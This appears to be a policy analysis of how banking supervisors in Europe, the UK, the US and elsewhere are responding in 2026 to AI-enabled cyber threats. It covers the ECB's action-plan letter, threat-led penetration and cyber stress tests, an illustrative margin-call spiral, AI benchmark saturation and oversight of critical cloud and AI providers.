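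Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to bank chief executives on 7 July 2026. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she asked boards and senior managers to judge whether their bank has enough money, staff and tools for faster patching, more testing and AI-enabled defence. Crisanto and colleagues report that Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), expects boards to receive timely information on how faster threats could affect their bank's ability to prevent attacks and recover from them.

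Directors don't need to be able to read code to decide whether to replace an old system this year or next, or how long customers can go without payments. Supervisors have a harder time telling whether the board's oversight is real, because minutes can record a discussion of cyber risk that changed nothing.

Personal penalties give a stronger incentive. In 2023 the UK's PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's failed 2018 IT migration. Such fines are rare, and this one was imposed on an executive rather than an outside director. The IMF staff do not ask for penalties on individuals.

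### Simulated attacks on live systems

In a penetration test, a firm pays people to break into its systems. A threat-led test is a more demanding version, in which the testers copy the methods of groups that attack similar firms, and do so on the systems the firm actually uses. DORA requires the more important financial firms to undergo one at least every three years. It works like this:

1. A small control team inside the firm organises the test and can stop it if something goes wrong. With the authority's agreement, it chooses which critical functions to target.
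2. An outside company studies who might attack the firm and how, and writes scenarios.
3. The testers, called the red team, spend at least 12 weeks trying to reach their targets. The firm's defenders don't know that it is a test.
4. Afterwards, testers and defenders go through the attack together. The firm writes a plan to fix what they found, and the authority certifies that the test followed the rules.

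The method comes from TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework that the ECB and the EU's national central banks published in 2018. Countries could choose whether to adopt it, but DORA later made this kind of test a legal requirement. The ECB updated TIBER-EU in 2025 so that authorities could use it as a manual for the new rules.

The UK's scheme, **CBEST**, is older. The Bank of England started it in 2014, and it follows much the same sequence. Regulators select the firms and publish common findings without naming them. The British tests that exposed weak system configurations in 2025 were part of this scheme.

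These tests are probably the best evidence a supervisor can get about a bank's defences, because they show what the defenders did rather than what their manual requires. But the testers stop before they cause damage, so they may prove that they could have shut down the payment system without showing how long the bank would have needed to restart it. Each test also covers only one firm, so it cannot show what would happen if five banks were unable to make payments on the same day.

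Three years is also a long time between tests. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would grow about 200-fold between tests (36 ÷ 4.7 gives 7.7 doublings). The projection is only a rough guide, but a bank that did well in 2025 cannot keep relying on that result until 2028.

### Tests that start after the break-in

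A cyber stress test begins where a penetration test ends, once the attack has succeeded.

The ECB ran its first cyber resilience stress test in 2024, with 109 banks. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and sent supporting documents. A sample of 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and show the results to supervisors, who visited the banks. The ECB used the findings in that year's assessments, but not to set the banks' capital.

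The ECB concluded in July 2024 that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It asked banks to ensure they could meet their own recovery targets, to assess their dependence on outside technology suppliers properly and to better estimate what an attack would cost them. Bitdefender, which sells security software and so has a commercial interest in reporting weaknesses, describes the results more harshly. It says most banks could activate their crisis plans, but many struggled with coordination and recovery, including the parts that depended on outside providers.

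The ECB did not publish results for individual banks, so outsiders can't tell how many would have recovered in time. Some weaknesses evidently remained two years later, when Buch's letter told banks to deal without delay with open findings, including those from the 2024 test.

The Bank of England has paid more attention to effects on the financial system. Its voluntary 2022 test used a scenario in which an attack corrupted the data behind retail payments. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants payments to go through by the end of the day they are due. The test suggested that a firm with corrupted data might be unable to meet that deadline, and that sending unreliable payments on time could do more harm than missing it. Another test, in 2024, led the Bank and the PRA to tell large banks to look beyond their own impact tolerances.

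A system-wide deadline needs an exception for cases in which speed makes things worse. A supervisor who checks only whether each bank can meet the deadline would miss those cases.

### Joining the technical test to a financial one

In a conventional bank stress test, the supervisor assumes a recession or a market crash and calculates each bank's losses. Cyber stress tests examine banks' computer systems. In the June Note, Adrian and colleagues proposed combining the two, with the length of an outage in the cyber test as the starting point for the financial test.

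Besides cash shortages and fire sales, the financial part would cover margin calls. Investors who trade futures and similar contracts usually do so through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller. When the price moves against an investor, the clearing house makes a margin call, a demand for cash to cover the loss, often by the next morning. An investor who cannot pay may lose the position, and so may have to sell something else at a bad price to raise the cash.

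The IMF staff do not spell out a scenario. One might run as follows, with invented figures:

1. **The attack.** Intruders use a flaw in common software to disable several banks on the same afternoon. The banks report how long they would need to restore customers' access to deposits. Most say three days.
2. **The market reaction.** Bond prices fall by 2%, because the stricken banks have stopped trading and nobody knows which bank is next.
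3. **The margin call.** A group of investment funds has bet on bonds through futures worth €100 billion. Each 1% fall costs them €1 billion, so the clearing house demands €2 billion by morning.
4. **The frozen cash.** The funds hold €1.5 billion in cash, but €1 billion of it is on deposit at the stricken banks. They can use only €0.5 billion.
5. **The first sale.** The funds sell bonds worth €1.5 billion to make up the difference.
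6. **The spiral.** Each €1 billion of sales pushes bond prices down by another 0.4%. The first sale therefore lowers prices by 0.6% and brings a new margin call of €0.6 billion. The funds sell €0.6 billion more, which brings a call of €0.24 billion, and so on.
7. **The response.** The central bank decides whether to lend cash, buy bonds or wait.

Each round of sales is 40% as large as the one before, so the total is €1.5 billion ÷ (1 − 0.4), or €2.5 billion. The table compares this with a case that has the same 2% fall, but in which the banks restore access to deposits before the margin call is due.

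| | Usable cash | First sale | Total sales | Total fall in bond prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits restored in time | €1.5bn | €0.5bn | €0.83bn | 2.3% |
| Deposits frozen for three days | €0.5bn | €1.5bn | €2.5bn | 3.0% |

The longer outage triples the sales, even though the market shock is the same in both cases. A technical test alone would show that most banks needed three days but not why that mattered, and a financial test alone would assume that the funds could reach their cash.

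The result depends heavily on how easily the market absorbs sales. If each €1 billion of sales lowered prices by 1% instead of 0.4%, every round of sales would be as large as the last, and the spiral would continue until somebody stepped in. During a cyberattack, the same amount of sales might well lower prices more than usual, because some of the banks that normally buy bonds from investors would be offline.

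Something similar happened without hackers in September 2022, when funds that managed money for pension schemes faced demands for cash after a sharp fall in the price of British government bonds. The funds' systems were all working, but selling bonds to pay pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds.

No authority appears to have published the results of an exercise in which real firms worked through the whole chain from cyberattack to fire sale, though separate projects have covered parts of it. The ECB's 2024 test covered recovery and asked banks to estimate their losses, but did not follow the effects into markets. In an exercise the Bank of England completed in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses worked through margin calls and asset sales, but the trigger was a market shock and everyone's systems worked. The New York Fed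 economists' study of payments simulates an attack and the resulting shortage of cash, but the banks did not take part.

Combining the pieces would be difficult, partly because the specialists who know how long a database takes to rebuild rarely work with those who model bond markets. Banks would also have to give honest estimates of their recovery times, even though long ones could raise questions about their finances. Even a fairly crude first exercise could be useful. In the example above, a central bank would learn that restoring access to deposits by the next morning matters more than many other repairs, and could ask banks to plan for that.

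### The ECB's letter of 7 July 2026

The ECB has gone further than most supervisors in turning general advice into a task with a date. Buch asked every bank that the ECB supervises directly to assess the new threat and submit an action plan by 31 October 2026. Each plan had to contain concrete measures, with people responsible for them, the resources they need and a timetable. An annex to the letter sets out six focus areas:

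1. **Exposed systems.** Identify all technology, including open-source components, keep the number of systems facing the internet to a minimum, and fix the most exposed ones first.
2. **Patching.** Prepare for larger and more frequent batches of fixes, with enough staff and with supplier contracts that allow for urgent changes.
3. **Detection.** Monitor access records and network traffic more closely for signs of a break-in.
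4. **Governance, funding, training and suppliers.** Check budgets and staffing, revise the limits on how much risk the bank accepts, and find out whether suppliers are ready for faster patching.
5. **Layered defences and modern systems.** Assume that attackers will get past the outer defences, divide networks, and replace or protect outdated technology.
6. **Response, recovery and information sharing.** Test backups and crisis plans, and run exercises for fast attacks on many systems, destructive attacks and the loss of a cloud service.

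The ECB wanted quick action on the first four areas and treated the last two as longer-term work. This order is open to question, because the longer-term group includes containment and recovery, which the IMF thinks matter most once attackers can get in quickly. The ECB probably chose this order because dividing an old network takes years, while a bank can take an unnecessary server off the internet in a day.

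To make time for the work, Buch moved the deadline for the annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. She also offered to consider changes to inspections and other reviews case by case, especially where they would occupy technology staff with matters outside the six areas. This partly meets what AFME wanted for banks' cyber specialists. The delay leaves supervisors without a fresh set of self-assessments for five more months, while attacks have been rising. It is probably justified, since an action plan for the current threat should be more useful to a supervisor than a routine questionnaire.

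According to one sentence near the end of the annex, banks could consider whether their view of risk still makes sense for decisions such as which loans to grant. A company that hackers shut down for a month may not repay its loan, so a bank can lose money from attacks on other companies.

The law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) calls the letter "a material escalation of supervisory expectations". The letter does increase the pressure on banks, but it creates no new legal duties. It relies on DORA, whose requirements Buch described as still valid, and much of the annex restates good practice. The added pressure comes from the deadline and the follow-up. Each bank's supervisory team will discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress, and a bank that has promised in writing to replace a system by a certain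 date will find it harder to delay the work.

The letter also moves some way towards the system-wide supervision the IMF proposed. The ECB will compare all the plans in what it calls a horizontal analysis and share its conclusions with the banks. This could reveal that many banks plan to rely on the same supplier or expect to hire the same scarce specialists. But the stated purpose is to find trends, challenges and areas for improvement, and comparing plans would not show how an outage at one bank would affect the others.

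Little is public about the plans so far. In the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers on 9 November, the supervisors reported no findings yet. They said they were assessing the plans and would share feedback on good practices.

The ECB's yearly assessment also suggests that banks have much work to do. It found deficiencies in cyber security and technology at 92% of banks and gave poor scores to almost three-quarters (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The figures came out on 20 November, less than three weeks after the deadline, so they can hardly reflect any improvement under the plans. The 92% figure needs careful interpretation, because a deficiency can be minor and inspectors who look hard at a large bank will nearly always find one. The poor scores are more worrying because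 they mean that supervisors know about weaknesses at most large banks, and that the difficulty is getting banks to fix them.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its members include the EU's central banks and financial supervisors. It can issue public warnings and recommendations, but it cannot inspect or fine a bank. In June 2026 its General Board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk to "severe", from "elevated" in March, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

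The ESRB adopted its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) on 25 June and published it on 7 July, the same day as the ECB's letter. The warning already mentions the letter and its October deadline, so the ESRB and the ECB evidently planned the two documents together.

The ESRB identifies four areas in which frontier AI weakens the financial sector:

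- **Time.** Models can produce in minutes or hours exploits that used to take experts days or weeks, while banks still need time to test patches.
- **Defenders' abilities.** Firms have to test their own systems with the help of frontier models and detect attackers who use them.
- **Concentration.** Firms depend on a few AI companies, which in turn depend on cloud providers and open-source software.
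- **Authorities' abilities.** Supervisors have to keep their expectations, stress tests and crisis preparations in step with the models.

The last item is unusual, since public authorities rarely list their own shortcomings among the causes of a systemic risk.

In its warning, the ESRB is more pessimistic about the next few years than the IMF was in its May post. It expects AI to strengthen defences as well, but only gradually, with a period of high risk until then. It also says that no fully effective framework exists to reduce the risk of simultaneous attacks on many institutions. Firms with less money and fewer specialists will take longer to adapt, and the weakest of them may affect the stability of the whole system.

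The warning is much less precise than the ECB's letter about what to do. The ESRB wants operators of payment systems to review their defences thoroughly, and financial authorities to make sure that boards are committed to dealing with the risk and are investing in doing so. The warning refers to existing penetration and stress tests but does not ask for a new one. The ESRB itself promises to reassess the danger every quarter and to consider whether test scenarios should change. The warning does not estimate how likely a systemic attack is or what it would cost. The change from "elevated" to "severe" is the judgement of senior officials, based mainly on what the models can do.

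*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the longer ESRB paper that accompanied the warning, covers the loss of time for defenders and the exposures that firms share. Its appendix contains hypothetical scenarios, which could be a starting point for the combined exercises that the IMF staff want if someone adds numbers and asks firms to take part.

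### Steps in other countries

The table gives the main steps outside Europe, from the survey by Crisanto and colleagues, which covers the period up to September 2026.

| Country or territory | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| United States | Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called in May for supervisors to follow developments, talk regularly with banks of all sizes and review their approach in light of industry feedback. |
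| Canada | OSFI published two bulletins, one on generative and agentic AI and one on frontier AI. |
| Hong Kong | The Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks come at machine speed, and is developing a new framework for testing response and recovery. |
| Singapore | The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the country's banking association set up a taskforce, which will also develop guidance on AI-enabled attacks. |
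| Japan | The Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan jointly sent financial institutions a formal request concerning short-term measures. |
| Australia | The banking and securities regulators held joint roundtables with the industry and published a checklist for boards and executives. |

As the survey describes them, none of these steps requires every large bank to submit a dated plan. The Federal Reserve is furthest from requiring one, since Bowman wants banks to keep the flexibility to adopt AI in ways that suit them. Hong Kong's framework may be closer to the IMF's ideas than the ECB's letter is, because it would test whether banks can recover, which a written plan cannot prove.

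### Do announced tests flatter the banks?

A bank that knows when a test will take place can put its best people on duty and rehearse recovering the one system the supervisor will ask about. Much of the ECB's 2024 test also relied on banks' own descriptions, and banks have good reason to describe their plans favorably.

This criticism applies less to threat-led penetration tests, because the defenders don't know that one is under way. In the 2024 stress test, supervisors could compare written answers with real recovery exercises at only 28 of the 109 banks.

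Preparing for a test can also be useful in itself, because a bank that repairs its backups for the test has better backups when a real attacker arrives. The benefit is small if the bank repairs only what it expects the supervisor to check. A supervisor could reduce this problem by announcing the week of the test but waiting until the morning of the test to choose which system the bank must restore. This would take little extra effort, though the supervisor would need to be careful with systems that customers are using.

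### Are there enough specialists?

More stress tests, more inspections and a comparison of over 100 action plans all require people who can judge whether a bank's network is well designed. Such people can usually earn more at a bank or a technology company than at a supervisor. Adrian and colleagues recognise this problem and want authorities to check regularly whether the sector has enough expertise, because threats now change faster than the usual supervisory cycle. They recommend hiring specialists but do not estimate how many would be needed or what they would cost.

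In the meantime, supervisors can use threat-led tests, in which the firm being tested pays outside companies to carry out the attack and the authority needs only a few people to oversee it. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has set up a division for what it calls "IT spotlight" inspections. Crisanto and colleagues report that these look at a narrow question and take far less time than a full review, so BaFin can react to a new threat without waiting for the next scheduled inspection. Supervisors can also drop less urgent work, as the ECB did when it postponed the questionnaire.

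None of this fully replaces expertise. A short inspection depends on an inspector who knows where to look, and someone has to recognise when an action plan is unrealistic. The shortage of expertise is probably the most serious practical obstacle to the IMF's proposals on supervision, and it would get worse if every authority started hiring at once.

### When AI benchmarks stop being informative

Supervisors also need to know how capable attackers' tools are, and they depend on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, so a more capable model could not score higher. Adrian and colleagues fear that supervisors who rely on such scores, or on developers' own assurances, will underestimate the newest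 models.

Even an unsaturated benchmark can mislead supervisors. According to Crisanto and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which test one skill at a time, and Mythos solved 68.6%. But Mythos was clearly ahead on complete network attacks and on writing exploits, which matter most to a bank. A supervisor who had followed only the single-skill results would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.5 higher for these tasks.

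Harder tests help only for a while. GPT-6.2 Astra already completes AISI's Zero Energy range every time, so it can no longer be used to distinguish between the strongest models either. More tests are on the way. The European Commission plans to be able to evaluate models itself in 2027, including for cyber security, but today's models will be old by then.

However, a saturated benchmark still shows the minimum that models can do, which is enough for most supervisory purposes. If models can reliably take over a simulated company network, a supervisor can treat simultaneous attacks on several banks as plausible without knowing exactly how much better the newest model is. Cyber stress tests depend even less on benchmarks, because they assume the attack has worked.

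Saturation is a bigger problem for the early warning of new AI capabilities that the IMF staff have in mind, because a saturated benchmark cannot show that a model has crossed a higher threshold. Supervisors who want such a warning will need access to unpublished tests by institutes like AISI. Otherwise, they will have to watch how quickly real attackers are moving, and will learn of the change only after it has affected some firms.

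## Who oversees the cloud, software and AI companies that banks share?

Supervisors can make a bank repair its own systems, but many of the systems a bank relies on belong to other companies. The May post's proposals did not cover those companies, and Adrian and colleagues added oversight of them in June.

The omission matters because a bank can manage only its own dependence on a supplier. It can negotiate a contract, check the supplier's security and plan how it would leave, but it can't see how many other banks rely on the same supplier or what they would do if that supplier failed. It also has little reason to pay for a less popular supplier to make the financial system safer, because other firms would get most of the benefit.

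The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third-party suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

### How authorities measure concentration

Concentration is the extent to which firms get a service from the same few providers. A common measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the providers' percentage shares. The HHI is 2,500 for four providers with equal shares and 10,000 for a single provider.

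Substitutability is how easily a firm could replace a provider. It is harder to measure with one number because it depends on whether alternatives exist, how long it would take to move the data, and whether the new provider has spare capacity.

In October 2025 the FSB published a report on monitoring the use of AI in finance. According to Adrian and colleagues, the report recommended that authorities develop indicators from surveys, contact with firms and shared data. It used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, as a case study of concentration among suppliers.

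DORA's registers of technology contracts are probably the best data available. They show which functions each contract supports and, for critical functions, the important subcontractors and how hard the provider would be to replace.

A hypothetical example shows why authorities need to combine the registers. Four banks each buy three critical services, each from a different supplier. There are six suppliers in total, and none serves more than two banks. Suppliers A and B both run their software on cloud X, while the other four each use a different host.

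| Bank | Payments | Customer login | Fraud checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | Supplier A (cloud X) | Supplier C | Supplier E |
| Bank 2 | Supplier A (cloud X) | Supplier D | Supplier F |
| Bank 3 | Supplier B (cloud X) | Supplier C | Supplier F |
| Bank 4 | Supplier B (cloud X) | Supplier D | Supplier E |

Suppose four banks each get only a third of their critical services from any one supplier, but all use cloud X for payments. Each bank looks diversified, yet if cloud X fails, none of the four can make payments. An authority could miss this risk if it checks how much each bank relies on each supplier but doesn't count how many banks use the same supplier for the same service.

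| What the authority counts | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct suppliers, all services | 17% | 1,667 |
| Hosts, all services | 33% (cloud X) | 2,222 |
| Direct suppliers, payments only | 50% | 5,000 |
| Hosts, payments only | 100% (cloud X) | 10,000 |

The problem is visible only in the last row, because the market looks healthy in the first. An authority therefore has to look at one function at a time and follow the chain of subcontractors to the end.

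The banks' answers about whether they could replace a supplier would also be misleading. Bank 1 might record that it could replace Supplier A with Supplier B. That would help if Supplier A went bankrupt, but not if cloud X, which both suppliers use, went down.

AI makes the chain harder to follow, because a bank may buy a customer service program without knowing which company's model runs inside it. Adrian and colleagues want clearer expectations for such "embedded" AI services.

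### The EU's oversight of critical providers

DORA gives the job of overseeing critical providers to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which deal with banking, insurance and securities markets. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they made their first choices, and DORA itself sets out most of what happens afterwards. ICT stands for information and communication technology. The process works as follows:

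1. **Collecting data.** The authorities gather the financial firms' registers.
2. **Assessing providers.** Together with national supervisors, they apply four criteria: how much a large failure would disrupt financial services, how important the provider's customers are to the system, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace.
3. **Hearing objections.** They notify the provider, which has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*.
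4. **Appointing an overseer.** One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer. It works with an examination team that includes national supervisors.
5. **Examining the provider.** The overseer can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations.
6. **Following up.** The provider has 60 days to state whether it will follow the recommendations or explain why not.

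The authorities designated 19 providers on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators such as Equinix, telecoms companies such as Orange, consultancies such as Accenture, and Bloomberg, which sells market data.

The overseer can impose a daily fine on a provider that refuses to supply information or allow an inspection. The fine can be up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover and can last at most six months, so the maximum total is about 0.5% of annual turnover. The overseer can't impose this fine on a provider just for rejecting a recommendation, but it can make the refusal public.

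As a last resort, national supervisors can impose a stronger sanction and require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the provider. That would be a serious threat to a company with several rivals. It is least credible against the providers that banks depend on most, because cutting off a cloud company that banks would need years to leave could cause the outage that supervisors want to prevent.

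### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury decides which providers to designate, usually on the advice of the Bank of England, the PRA or the FCA. By law, it can designate a provider only if a failure or disruption there could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, the Treasury writes to the company, which has three months to respond. The Treasury then has up to three more months to decide whether the company is a critical third party. It also tells the company which of its services are material, because stricter rules apply to those.

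A designated company must map what its important services depend on, manage risks from its own suppliers, test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents to regulators and customers. Regulators can demand information, commission an independent review or order the company to act. They can't fine it, but they can censure it publicly or restrict its sales to financial firms.

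Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect at the start of 2025. The Treasury took another 18 months to designate any company. During that time, in October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud centres in Virginia disrupted services at several British banks, including Lloyds.

The first four designations cover the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and took effect on 13 July 2026. The second group, announced on 17 November, includes BlackRock and Bloomberg, along with Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply payment and other financial technology (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

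That brings the number of designated companies to nine, and the government expects the total to stay small. Oversight applies only to the services that matter to the financial system. BlackRock, for instance, also provides investment software to other institutions, and its designation does not cover the whole company.

### US powers under the Bank Service Company Act

The United States has had a version of this power since 1962. The **Bank Service Company Act** lets federal bank regulators examine and regulate certain services that a bank outsources, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. Regulators can do this without first putting the supplier on a list.

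The agencies concentrate on the suppliers they consider most important and share their findings with those suppliers' bank customers. Unlike the EU, they don't publish a list of these suppliers, so outsiders can't easily tell which companies they examine or how often.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Amazon let them read certain documents on its laptops but did not let them take anything away. A legal right to examine a cloud company may not be enough if examiners see only what the company chooses to show them.

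The Act also covers only suppliers to banks. When a 2023 ransomware attack on a cloud provider hit credit unions, their federal regulator had no power to examine such suppliers because Congress had let a temporary grant of that power expire in 2001. The Act lets the agencies examine a company that serves a single bank, but it has no test of how much the whole sector relies on one supplier and doesn't require the agencies to count how many banks use it.

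### AI developers and open-source software

No company whose main business is developing AI models was on the EU or UK list by early December 2026. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that such companies were likely to meet the EU's DORA criteria in future. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime. The authorities have set no timetable.

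Google and Microsoft are on both lists and sell AI models through their clouds. Overseers can ask the two companies how they manage those services, but this gives overseers no direct power over a separate developer whose model a cloud company resells. The European authorities have been questioning vendors about frontier AI risks and will use the answers to plan their oversight, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent detect and manage AI*.

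DORA already affects AI developers indirectly, through the duties it places on banks. A bank that buys an AI service for a critical function must check the supplier and include terms on security, audits and termination in the contract. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) tells suppliers to expect closer scrutiny of their cyber security and subcontractors after a statement by the European authorities on 31 July. But if a large AI developer refuses to change its standard contract, a small bank can do little except buy from someone else.

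In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act could apply to a developer that provides a covered service to a bank, even if the developer has not been designated. Congress wrote the Act with bookkeeping and cheque processing in mind, and it is less clear how far it would apply to a general-purpose model that bank employees use for many tasks.

**Open-source software** fits these regimes badly because it often has no provider in the legal sense. A bank can download a free component without signing a contract, so the component may never appear in a register of contracts. Its maintainers may be volunteers who don't know the bank uses it. For example, many firms used Log4j, but no financial authority could have designated it.

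Authorities can still ask banks and designated companies how they track open-source components. GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks* notes that the European authorities see a role for open-source maintainers in managing the risk. This gives the maintainers no money or legal duties. Outside financial regulation, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes companies responsible for the security of the products they sell, including the open-source parts, and places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects.

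This is a large gap in provider oversight, and designating more companies would do little to close it. Funding maintenance and security checks for the most widely used components would probably help more.

### Can overseers influence global companies?

Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over cloud providers. The Dora list names European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but the decisions that determine how safe their clouds are may be made in the United States. The list names the parent company for some others, such as IBM and Bloomberg.

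DORA deals with part of this problem. EU financial firms may use a critical provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated critical. The overseer can also inspect premises abroad, but only if the provider consents and the foreign government does not object.

Supporters of direct oversight can reasonably argue that the information and influence it gives authorities matter more than formal penalties. An overseer that sees how a cloud company handles flaws can compare it with others and press for changes that no single bank could obtain. Large providers have a reason to make those changes because they want to keep their financial customers. Cooperation between authorities also reduces the chance that a company will tell each of them something different. In January 2026 the European authorities signed an agreement with the UK regulators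 on overseeing critical providers, Business Quarter reports.

There is little evidence yet that this oversight works. As of July 2026, the European authorities had taken no enforcement action against a critical provider, according to PwC Legal's *Financial Services*. The companies may be cooperating, or the overseers may have barely started. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Whether critical providers patch faster would be a good practical test of the regime.

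Overseers may also be overlooking important companies. The trade publication A-Team Insight points out that providers missing from the EU list have had disruptive incidents. The list omits CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and had a widespread outage on the day the authorities published the list. Counting contracts identifies the companies that banks know they depend on, but it can miss companies that supply the banks' suppliers.

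### Could official lists make concentration worse?

In his July post, Adrian warned authorities against policies that implicitly favour a small set of approved AI providers or push firms towards the same choices. If a designated AI company and a smaller rival both offer good models, a bank may see the designated company as safer, because regulators inspect it and nobody at the bank will have to defend an unusual choice. If enough banks reason this way, oversight intended to address concentration will make them more dependent on the same few companies.

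Regulators reply that designation is not approval. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that designation differs from authorisation and concerns only the resilience of services to financial firms. UK rules also forbid designated companies from implying that regulators endorse them. But the list of designated companies is public, so a company doesn't have to advertise its status. The AI companies' interest in joining the EU regime suggests that they see some advantage in designation, although they may simply prefer dealing with one European overseer to answering separate questions from every bank.

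The concern is reasonable but probably minor for cloud computing, because banks had chosen the same few companies long before anyone designated them. It is stronger for AI models, because the market is younger and banks are still deciding which to use. The minimum standards that Adrian wants for key providers could have the same effect if only the largest companies can afford to meet them. Authorities could use each year's DORA registers to check whether designated providers gain critical contracts faster than others.

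### Is it realistic to use several clouds?

A bank with a multi-cloud arrangement uses more than one cloud company. In the most demanding version, called active-active, the same service runs on several clouds at once, so it can continue if one fails. Form3, one of the UK's designated companies, told Wraight that it runs its payment technology this way.

European authorities are encouraging firms to prepare alternatives. In November 2026 the ECB recommended that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud providers and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* ("The ECB warns about dependence on the AI giants"). *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports similar pressure on clearing houses.

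Form3's example shows that the arrangement is possible for a specialised payment service, but a large bank has thousands of applications, many of which use features that only one cloud company offers. The bank would have to rewrite those applications, keep two sets of data synchronised and employ people who know both systems. Using two clouds for different services is much easier, but it doesn't provide a backup, and a failure at either company may stop something important, as in the four-bank example.

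Even a true backup protects less than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose each of two clouds is down for 0.1% of the year, or about 8.8 hours:

- If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year (0.1% × 0.1% of a year).
- If a tenth of each cloud's downtime has a cause that hits both at once, they will be down together for about 53 minutes.

Shared causes would then account for nearly all the remaining downtime. A second cloud protects well against a fire or a local configuration mistake, which is unlikely to affect two companies at once. It protects less well against an attacker with a new exploit for Linux, because both clouds run Linux.

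A bank could reasonably keep an active second cloud for its most urgent payments and rely on tested backups for the rest. For AI services, the fallback might be a second model or a way for staff to do the work without AI. A second model is often easier to connect than a second cloud, but it can give different answers to the same request, so the bank has to test it on the bank's own tasks in advance.

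## How would firms and authorities share information and respond together?

In May the IMF asked for more information sharing but did not say what firms should share. The term covers three activities:

| Activity | What a firm shares | With whom | How fast | What the recipients do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Attackers' methods, tools and internet addresses | Other firms, often through an industry body, and sometimes government | Minutes to days | Block the attacker and search their own networks for the same intruder |
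| Vulnerability disclosure | A technical description of a software flaw, often with proof that an exploit works | The software's maker or maintainers, sometimes through a coordinator | Privately at once; publicly when a patch exists or after an agreed period, often 90 days | Write and distribute a patch |
| Incident reporting | Which services failed, who is affected and, later, why | Supervisors | First notice within hours or days, fuller reports over weeks | Judge whether the trouble is spreading and coordinate a response |

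Threat intelligence is most useful when every likely target has it. But details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so as few people as possible should have them until a patch exists. A general call to share more information is therefore sensible for threat intelligence but risky if it includes unpatched flaws.

### Warning other firms

Financial firms share information about cyberattacks mainly through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit founded in the United States in 1999, with member firms in dozens of countries. A bank that sees a new kind of attack can send FS-ISAC the details, anonymously if it prefers, and FS-ISAC passes them to other members. The sender marks who may see the information, from red (only the recipients) to clear (anyone).

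An intruder can spread to a second system within half an hour, so a warning that an analyst has to read and retype will often come too late. Many firms therefore exchange warnings in a standard format that security software can read, which lets a bank start blocking a hostile address within minutes.

Lists of hostile addresses and files probably help less than they used to, because an attacker with AI can easily change both for each target. Adrian and colleagues also note that the vast majority of detected attacks involved no malicious software, since intruders moved through authorised pathways and trusted systems. A description of the attacker's method stays useful for longer. For example, a bank can act on a warning that someone is phoning help desks, posing as a locked-out employee and asking for a new password.

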